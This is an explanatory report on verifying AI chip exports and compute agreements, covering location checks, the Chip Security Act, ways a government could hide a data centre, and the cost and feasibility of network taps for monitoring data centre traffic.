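Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options in September 2026. It judged timed signals and physical inspections to be the two best ways to verify a chip's location, with signals the more cost-effective. It recommends a signal-based system supported by a small number of inspections. The strength ratings in the table come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which does not rate sworn declarations. For those, the table uses the paper's rating for checks of export documents, the nearest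 equivalent.

| Check | Cost | Strength | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High, since trained staff visit each site | High | Replica servers, advance warning |
| Random return of chips | Couriers, secure storage, spare chips | High, but untried | Swapped serial numbers |
| Live video inspection | Lower than a visit | Medium | Staged scenes, AI-generated video |
| Sworn declaration | Low | Low | False statements, forged papers |
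| Timed signals | Under $1 million, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | High, but new | Extracted keys, compromised landmarks |

Signals and inspections are worth combining because they have different weaknesses. A landmark can test thousands of chips every day but cannot detect one that is switched off, whereas an inspector can open the crate and check for it. Inspectors could also use the signals to decide where to go first.

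Sworn declarations make more sense for some owners than the table suggests. The House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), an early version of the American bill, would accept them only from companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, that keep the chips under their continuous and secure control. An American cloud company that lied about its data centre in Malaysia would risk prosecution at home. Rival governments could not rely on this threat, because the company would answer to the state whose compliance is in doubt.

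### Law and practice in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The department may choose among on-site audits, timed signals and other methods. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

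Congress has not yet enacted the Chip Security Act. Eastland reported in Business Standard in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but both chambers still have to vote on the final package.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location methods are brittle and that the required mechanisms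 could open new security holes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill does not require kill switches or any other feature that would hinder a chip.

Engineers have shown that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but the method is untested at scale, and nobody has published results from a large fleet whose owners were trying to cheat. Foreign customers may also object. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as back doors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

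In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, which is open-source software that customers install on their servers. It sends readings on the chips' condition and location to an Nvidia cloud service, but it cannot switch a chip off. An Nvidia official said the company can estimate a chip's position from communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* reports that the software can also confirm a chip's identity cryptographically on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

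The software was voluntary at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia then required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery and that the software covers more than 100,000 processors.

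That is about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Nvidia has not given a timetable or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. A smuggled chip will normally show up only as one that never reports, so much will depend on whether Nvidia compares the chips that report with a full list of those it shipped.

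### Who is using the chip?

A chip's location does not show what it computes or for whom. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The timed reply would be the same in both cases. Megaspeed's largest customer is the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* (UA.News). Even if every Megaspeed chip is where Nvidia counted it, Chinese developers could have used many of them over the internet.

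The US rule of November 2026 that tightened controls on chip production also addresses this remote access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Linked sites count together towards the limit. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies, and customers elsewhere who train models on their behalf.

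The limit of 12 million units equals roughly 758 H100s or 333 B200s. In 100 days, 758 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations at the same 40 per cent efficiency. They would need more than a year to reach 10^25. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent a useful amount of computing power but makes the largest training runs difficult. A company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers, since the rule adds up only linked sites.

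Enforcement depends on customer records. Suppliers must find out whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the operator refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that later starts serving a large Chinese customer also needs authorisation. The rule took effect on 19 November, and operators with existing arrangements have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule works mainly through controls on hardware. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access itself, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

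Auditors could compare a cloud company's customer list with its records of how much computing power each customer received. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives these audits a medium rating. They might expose a Chinese company buying through a shell company, but they would not reveal whether the customer trained a model or only ran one.

Outsiders can sometimes learn from a finished model what chips it was trained on. In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs examined several Chinese models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. Developers fill a new model with pseudo-random numbers before training, and the pattern depends partly on how many processing blocks the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. According to *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*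 in Tom's Hardware, the group reproduced the process and found a match with Blackwell chips. The match disappeared when the group changed the number of blocks. The researchers could also estimate how many chips the developers had used, but they could not tell whether those chips were smuggled into China or rented legally abroad.

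## Could a government hide an AI data centre?

A government that has kept some chips out of the records still has to house, power and cool them. How easily others would notice depends first on how many chips it needs.

### How large the site must be

By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. Each chip draws about 700 watts, and the servers and network switches around it roughly double that. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to need about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW per chip. At 1.4 kW each, the 29,000 chips need about 40 MW, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use. A government could instead use a third of the chips for 300 days, which would take under 14 MW,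 but it would have to keep the secret three times as long.

Training a model to the same capability also takes fewer operations every year, as researchers find better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated this gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Scher and Thiergart (2024) used an older estimate of threefold a year. The table applies both rates to the 40 MW site.

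| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 29,000 chips, 40 MW |
| 1 | 9,600 chips, 14 MW | 4,800 chips, 7 MW |
| 2 | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 800 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 1,100 chips, 1.5 MW | 130 chips, 0.2 MW |

The lower rows are extrapolations that assume the hidden project knows the latest methods. The starting point may also be too high. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so some very capable models could already be trained in a smaller building.

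Better chips reduce the power needed further. *Google Omaha* (2026), a site profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the data centre has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and that its computers use 237 MW. Epoch expects the site to have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by late 2028, running on 395 MW. At that efficiency, the equivalent of 29,000 H100s would need only about 13 MW, even without better algorithms.

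### Looking from above

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods. A state can use five of them without the suspect's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five need access to sites or specially built chips. Inspectors can't visit a hidden site until they know where it is, so the search has to start with the first five.

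Remote sensing mostly means satellite pictures, and Epoch AI uses public ones to find data centres and estimate their power. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To estimate a site's power, Epoch counts the cooling units outside and measures their fans, though TechSpot reports that the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two.

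Epoch has used this method to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. But it was looking for companies that file building permits and announce their projects, which makes their sites easier to find. Even so, some sites were too obscure to find, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch warned that many sites under 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

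Joshua Clymer ran the best available test of how small a site can get before satellites miss it. A program he built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the difference to cooling equipment. They assume 1 kW per chip, slightly less than the figure above.

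| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The 10,000 chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of cooling towers on such a small building is odd enough to attract attention. But a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks like any other from outside.

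Clymer's result comes from a single test on a small sample, in which nobody was trying to hide a data centre. A real search would also have to deal with false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a hundred and an agency ran it on a million large buildings, the agency would have to rule out 10,000 false alarms by other means.

Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025) published a satellite image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW data-centre building with rooftop cooling installed and a reported start date of October 2025. The company's thermal review in March 2026 concluded that the building was not operating. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, and both knew where to look. Finding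 an unknown site by its heat is harder, because factories and power stations are hot too.

Wasil and colleagues consider a data centre's heat difficult to mask, but they suggest that building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water could hide it. The physics supports the second method. A 40 MW site that released all its heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm the water by only about 0.1 °C once the heat had mixed in.

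Teague and colleagues considered whether a government could hide a whole data centre under the sea. They conclude that thermal sensors would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water, and that listening for it would work only slightly better. Construction would be much easier to spot. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill with pressure vessels. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and they normally broadcast their positions.

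Repairs would be harder still. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. To fix many faults in such clusters, someone has to unplug a part or clean a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The project would need a lot of spare equipment and would still run late. A government would more likely choose a tunnel or a disguised factory, where technicians can walk in.

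### Following the electricity and the money

AI chips in heavy use draw power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with a utility's records could therefore look for large, steady loads. But many legitimate customers also have them, including smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point to 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which probably leaves out many Chinese ones. A search for loads as small as 100 kW would flag millions of ordinary businesses.

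A foreign verifier would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records. The state could also generate the power itself. Wasil and colleagues mention a data centre inside a power plant, which could draw electricity without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One of them could run the 40 MW site, and few governments would let inspectors near a naval reactor.

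Purchasing records could also help investigators find a hidden data centre. Customs officers could look for chip imports that exceed what a country's declared data centres need, and banks could report unusual payments to hardware suppliers. American banks already report suspicious transactions, and in the early 2010s one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million. However, shell companies can disguise the buyer, and a country that makes its own chips has no imports to record.

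A data centre also needs more than chips. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on LessWrong, proposes combining shipping records with building permits, grid connection requests, water use and job advertisements. A warehouse whose operator orders transformers, uses a lot of water and recruits network engineers is more suspicious than one whose operator does only one of these. The proposal would work best in countries that publish such records, but a government can keep its own project out of them.

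Purchasing records can limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that much of the rest can be traced too. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could still be up to about 35 times as large as the 29,000-chip example.

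### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements. They put more weight on information from people, gathered through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. A secret project can hide its cooling system, but it needs electricians, technicians and researchers who know what they are working on.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and Soviet spies still got inside it. Suppose each member of a project independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With n people, the chance that at least one does so is

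P = 1 − 0.99^n

The chance is over 99 per cent for 500 people but about 39 per cent for 50. The real chance could be much lower, because a government can choose people for their loyalty, hide the building's purpose from most of them, and threaten their families. Smaller runs need fewer people, so this method will become less effective as compute needs fall, as will satellite detection.

Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In a case against the bank Merrill Lynch, which had misused customers' funds, three people received $83 million from a $415 million settlement. They could report their employer to a government that wanted the information, but an engineer in a secret state project would have to reach a foreign or international body and might never be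 able to go home.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that staff do not have to find a safe way to contact them. Interviewers could ask people separately about the same events and compare their answers. They could also ask staff at declared laboratories where their former colleagues have gone, since a secret project would probably recruit from those laboratories. Inspectors could not meet people whose existence the state conceals. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie-detection technology would be open to abuse.

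Intelligence agencies can search for a hidden data centre without anyone's consent, but a single isolated site may give them few communications to intercept, because its chips exchange data inside the building. Even if they find one, other governments may not believe the accusation without seeing the evidence, and publishing that evidence could expose an informant.

Public sources do not show how small a site the best agencies could find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that data centres remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately hides them. If a state actively hid its data centres, they think nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. The 29,000-chip site falls within that range even before algorithms improve.

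A government may not need a new building to hide AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that a state could keep extra chips in a declared data centre, whether in the server rooms, in areas that supposedly contain no chips, or in secret rooms. The data centre's declared use would then explain the cooling towers and the power bill. Inspectors would have to compare the building with its plans, search for undeclared equipment and put cameras in the areas that should contain no chips.

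### Splitting the run between small sites

A cheat might also avoid having any large site. This is difficult with ordinary training methods, because the chips exchange their results after every step. *Agora* (2026) describes large runs as normally relying on very fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. Distributed training is designed to work without them.

The largest published attempt over ordinary internet connections, as of March 2026, was a language model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the participants cut the traffic between them:

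1. Each participant takes the same copy of the model and trains it for 30 steps on its own share of the data.
2. It calculates how much each parameter has changed.
3. It keeps only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounds them coarsely, and carries what it has left out into the next round.
4. The participants exchange these small files, average the changes and update the model.

Each change takes 14 bits to send, 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A full update is about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for all the parameters at 32 bits each. Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which fit in a single server.

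The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023, scored 65.6, though it did better on some other tests. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. With 1.1 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

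That is half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but about 200 times less than 10^26.

Other experiments are much smaller. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested an 800-million-parameter model on eight chips. Training over links of 300 megabits a second was more than 20 times slower than over a data-centre network 300 times as fast, but with compression it was almost as quick as over the data-centre network.

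Google trained a Gemini model across several data centres on a far larger scale, using 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips by outside estimates. The run used Google's own high-speed network, so it does not show that ordinary connections would be enough. A government could lay private fibre between its sites, but it would then have more construction to hide.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that splits a run on 100,000 H100s between 20 sites, and suppose that this raises the cost by 30 per cent. With the same increase, the 29,000-chip run would need about 38,000 chips. A state could split these between eight sites of roughly 5,000 chips, each using about 7 MW, which is below the size at which Clymer's program worked.

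More sites also mean more chances of being caught. If a verifier has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of eight sites, and the chances are independent, it will find at least one 57 per cent of the time. With 38 sites of 1,000 chips and a 2 per cent chance for each, it will still find at least one 54 per cent of the time. Splitting the run therefore helps a cheat only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. The move from cooling towers to ordinary chillers suggests that it might. But 38 buildings need more guards and technicians than one, and any of these workers might reveal the project. The sites must also exchange data, although an encrypted file of a few gigabytes would hardly stand out from normal internet traffic.

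### Whether size still matters

The leading companies' sites are becoming easier to detect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if trends continue, the largest training run in two years' time could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Even at the efficiency Epoch expects in Omaha in 2028, that would need more than a gigawatt of power. No government could hide such a site for long. A rival with 29,000 H100s would have only about 1 per cent of the site's computing power.

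On this view, a hidden project is tolerable because it stays behind the leaders. The size of the gap depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 29,000 chips could match the 2.5-million-chip run about two and a half years later, provided the project learns the new methods. At threefold a year, it would take about four years. The project stays that far behind only while the leaders keep advancing, so it can catch up if an agreement makes them stop.

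The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered this problem in Plan A, its scenario for a deal between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader quoting the group under *Additional research for Plan A* gives its estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, that a Chinese project that began diverting chips a year before the deal would have 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The group says it remains very uncertain and that its members disagreed.

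If today's 20.2 million frontier chips all performed like H100s, a hidden 1.5 per cent of them would be about 300,000 chips, enough for ten runs of 10^26 operations at once. That would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to prevent any such run. It might be acceptable in Plan A, where the concern is whether the hidden project can overtake everyone else and the declared data centres keep growing.

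The decade in Plan A also depends on restricting research into better algorithms, since new methods can spread to a hidden project more easily than new chips can. Without that restriction, a hidden project would become easier to conceal over time. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the power needed for the 40 MW site's work would fall below 10 MW in about nine months. At a threefold yearly gain, it would take about 15 months. A state that hoped to deter cheating by threatening sabotage would face the same problem, because it would have to find the site first. One reader of the project's post asked what would stop the hidden team from rediscovering the forbidden methods. Satellites and electricity records would be little help in detecting that, so a verifier would have to rely on someone in the team talking.

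## How does a tap on the network cables show what a data centre is doing?

Once inspectors have found a data centre, one way to learn what its chips are computing is to record the data passing between the machines. Chips must exchange data to work together on a large model, and the results must leave the building before anyone outside can use them. A network tap records this data by copying the traffic on a cable while the original continues to its destination.

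The research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates what taps for this purpose would cost and where they would work. It finds that they are cheap where cables leave the building and get harder to install closer to the chips. Its figures come from data sheets, retail prices and rough calculation, not from measurements in a working AI data centre.

### What the networks carry

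Much of the note uses one example, a unit of 32 servers with eight H100s each, 256 chips in all. The server maker Supermicro sells this configuration, and xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre from these units.

North-south traffic passes between the data centre and the outside world. It includes users' questions, the model's answers and commands from staff who run the machines remotely. East-west traffic stays inside the data centre. It includes the training data and model weights that servers read from storage, and the checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model) that they save there during training.

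The rest of the east-west traffic runs between the AI chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another. In training, several copies of the model also exchange gradients, the corrections each copy calculates from its share of the data.

The networks have several levels. Chips in a server exchange data over short links, servers connect to "leaf" switches, and leaf switches connect to "spine" switches, which can link the unit to others. A tap at one level copies all the traffic that crosses that level but misses traffic that stays below it. For example, if the only taps are between units, two servers in the same unit can exchange gradients without being recorded.

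Operators may run separate cables for each kind of traffic or let some kinds share switches. Cisco's reference design gives each eight-GPU server ten network adapters and divides them between north-south and east-west traffic. Separate cables help a verifier, because a cable's position is harder to fake than an address label in the data.

| Tapped traffic | What the tap can show | What it misses | Equipment cost, as a share of the data centre |
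|---|---|---|---|
| North-south, at the building's edge | Requests, answers, remote commands | The computation itself, and messages hidden in permitted traffic | About 0.01% |
| Storage | Which models and data the servers load, when they save checkpoints | Extra use of a model already in memory | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Between chips, on optical links | Large training runs, fragments of individual computations | Exchanges below the level of the tap | About 0.2–1.5% |

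The case for starting with the cables that connect a data centre to the outside is that a secret job needs instructions from outside, and its results are useful only if they get out. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 GPUs produces 100 million tokens a second, and its owner wants to smuggle out a thousandth of them. At 16 to 32 bits per token, the owner would have to disguise 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second as permitted traffic.

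Cankaya guesses that strict rules on the format and timing of messages could reduce the hidden capacity to around 100 bits a second. At that rate, sending a 100-gigabyte file of weights out of the data centre would take about 250 years, though a short command or a one-word answer would still get through. The note calls this figure the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps alone are enough.

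The owner could also move data without using the cables. Someone might carry a disk out, so the building needs guards. Researchers have sent about 1,000 bits a second over three metres in laboratory tests, using stray radio waves from a computer's memory. Jamming equipment could suppress such signals.

### Passive and active taps

A passive optical tap is a splitter. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together so that a fixed share of the light crosses from one to the other. The tap has no electronics, does not delay the traffic and cannot change it. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a later working draft, points out that both sides can examine such a splitter under a microscope, which is much easier than proving that a processor has no back door.

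An active tap receives the signal, converts it into bits and sends it out again. This adds a delay, and the link goes down if the tap fails. But the tap can also even out the timing of messages and rewrite their headers (the delivery information attached to each packet), and a prover might otherwise hide data in either.

Active taps suit the building's edge, where users would hardly notice a small extra delay because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a gateway at the edge that combines active and passive taps. Between chips, even small delays can slow the whole computation, so Cankaya prefers passive splitters.

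Either kind of tap can stay simple. It reads the headers, records a hash of the contents and leaves any analysis to separate machines.

### The light budget

A splitter takes light from a link that may have little to spare. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

loss = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that gets through)

Decibels are convenient because the losses along a cable can be added together. A 90/10 splitter sends 90 per cent of the light onwards and 10 per cent to the monitor. The live link loses −10 × log₁₀(0.9), or about 0.46 dB, and the monitoring side loses 10 dB.

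DR4, a common type of 400-gigabit link, sends four streams of light over up to 500 metres of single-mode fibre. Corning, which makes fibre and taps, quotes the industry standard for DR4 in its white paper *Network Performance* (2024). The transmitter must emit at least −2.9 dBm, and the receiver must work with as little as −5.9 dBm, where 0 dBm is one milliwatt. In the worst case, everything between them can therefore lose no more than 3.0 dB in total.

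Cankaya assumes 0.35 dB for each connection between cables and 0.4 dB per kilometre of fibre. Besides the 0.46 dB, the splitter itself wastes up to 0.2 dB, and the two splices that join it to the cable cost 0.1 dB. For a 500-metre link with four connections, the margin is

3.0 − (4 × 0.35) − (0.5 × 0.4) − (0.46 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.64 dB

The same sum for other arrangements gives these margins:

| Cabling, 500 m | No tap | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
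|---|---|---|---|
| Four connections, through patch panels | 1.40 dB | 0.64 dB | 0.88 dB |
| Two connections, direct cable | 2.10 dB | 1.34 dB | 1.58 dB |

The note classes a link as feasible if its margin is at least 1.5 dB, marginal if it is 0.5 to 1.5 dB, and infeasible if it is lower. By these thresholds, only the 95/5 splitter on a direct cable is feasible at full length, and the other three tapped links are marginal. In the summary, however, Cankaya calls both splitters feasible with either kind of cabling. Cutting the fibre to 100 metres saves only 0.16 dB. If the connectors reflect more light than the standard assumes, the budget falls to 2.7 dB, and a 90/10 splitter on the four-connection link would leave a margin of just 0.34 dB.

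Transceivers (the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back) often tolerate much more signal loss than the standard requires. Corning tested several types of 400-gigabit transceiver with a 50:50 splitter, which in theory uses up the whole 3.0 dB allowance. All of them worked, with at least 4.3 dB to spare.

But these were bench tests on a few modules. A large data centre has many thousands of links, some of them old or dirty. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which the light reaching some receivers fell below −8 dBm. Even half a decibel of extra loss would make more of the weakest links fail, and one brief fault can interrupt a training job that depends on every chip.

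Many existing data centres use multimode fibre for short links because its transceivers are cheaper. This fibre loses 3 dB per kilometre and leaves room only for a 95/5 splitter on a direct cable, which sends 5 per cent of the light to the monitor. Cankaya does not expect a monitor to read such a faint copy. To use taps, operators would have to replace the transceivers and fibre at one level of the network. The note estimates that this would add about 1 per cent to the data centre's cost, or 0.1 per cent if the operator orders suitable parts from the start.

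The monitor could read the signal from a strong transmitter but not from the weakest ones. A typical DR4 transmitter emits 0 to +3 dBm in each stream, so after a loss of 10 dB the monitor receives −10 to −7 dBm. The best simple receiver that Cankaya found for this speed needs −9.7 dBm, which leaves a margin of −0.3 to +2.7 dB. Extra losses in the splitter and splices reduce the margin to between −0.6 and +2.4 dB.

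A 95/5 splitter is better for the live link but weakens the monitor's signal by another 3 dB, which leaves nearly every transmitter's signal too weak for the simple receiver to read. Avalanche photodiodes, a more sensitive kind of detector already sold in long-distance transceivers, work down to about −12.1 dBm. They would give a 90/10 tap a margin of at least 1.8 dB with typical transmitters and make many 95/5 taps readable.

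Faster links make the problem worse. At double the signalling rate, the best published simple receiver needs −4.8 dBm, so a 90/10 tap delivers 2 to 5 dB too little power and probably needs an optical amplifier. An industry forecast put 2026 shipments of 1.6-terabit transceivers, which use this rate, at about 22 million. Taps designed for today's 400-gigabit links may therefore be out of date by the time states agree to install them.

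### What it costs to watch the edge

The cost at the building's edge depends on how much data a busy AI service sends out. Cankaya works this out from figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek:

1. A server of eight chips similar to H100s produces about 14,800 tokens a second. In a 32-server unit, 26 servers would produce answers while six process users' prompts, so the unit sends out about 385,000 tokens a second.
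2. A common message format wraps each token in labels, which brings it to about 250 bytes. The unit then sends 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits.
3. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such units and sends about 600 gigabits a second.
4. To allow for all other traffic, Cankaya multiplies this by 100, to 60 terabits a second.

Each tap would handle 400 gigabits a second with one field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. It also needs a transceiver on each side. For 60 terabits, the equipment costs

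150 FPGAs × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01 per cent. That covers parts but not installation, guards, protective enclosures or storage for the recorded data. Even if these made the total ten times higher, it would still be only about 0.1 per cent of the cost of Colossus 1.

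The hundredfold allowance is the least certain number. Cankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre, and the later overview lists this as an open question. Image generation is probably not a problem. It produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as text in Cankaya's tests, but the labels around each text token already inflate the estimate by a similar order of magnitude.

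Training one model across several data centres could exceed the allowance, because the sites would send gradients to each other through the edge. Inspectors would then have to sample that traffic using taps at every site taking part.

A tap's reliability matters more than its price. At $2 per million tokens, a unit producing 385,000 tokens a second earns about $67,000 a day, and it loses all of that income if an active tap on its only outside link fails. Operators would want spare taps ready to take over.

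### Why inside traffic has to be sampled

Far more data moves inside the building. Cankaya assumes that the links from one 256-GPU unit to its neighbours run through eight spine switches with 64 ports each, or 512 ports at 400 gigabits a second:

8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204.8 Tb/s

Elsewhere the note refers to 256 fibres for the same unit. Its footnotes explain the difference, because they assume a network in which each switch has as many ports facing the unit as facing the rest of the data centre. Half of the 512 ports therefore connect to the unit itself, and 256 links leave it, one per GPU. Each link carries 400 gigabits a second in both directions, which again makes 204.8 terabits. ("Fibres" here means links, since a DR4 link contains eight strands.)

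Recording all the traffic in one unit at full load would take about 2.2 exabytes (2.2 million terabytes) of storage a day. The unit's links could carry about 340 times as much traffic as Cankaya's basic estimate for the edge of the whole 200,000-GPU site.

The note therefore proposes putting a passive splitter on every link but recording only a small sample of the traffic. The split-off light from all 256 links goes to an optical switch, which connects one link at random to a recorder. One link carries about 0.4 per cent of the traffic. If the equipment records for about a fortieth of the time, it captures 0.01 per cent of the traffic, or 20 gigabits a second on average.

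The optical switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With splitters, detectors and other parts, Cankaya estimates that the sampler would cost about $25,000 per unit. Judging by the price of Colossus 1, a unit itself costs about $12 million, so the sampler adds roughly 0.2 per cent to the cost. Even this small sample could amount to 220 terabytes a day for each unit. The note names storage and the price of optical parts as the main limits on how much to record.

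Small samples can still be useful. A piece of a gradient depends on the exact model and data that produced it, so it can identify a training step almost like a fingerprint. If 1 per cent of the recorded pieces came from a secret job, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The calculation is the same as for missing chips.

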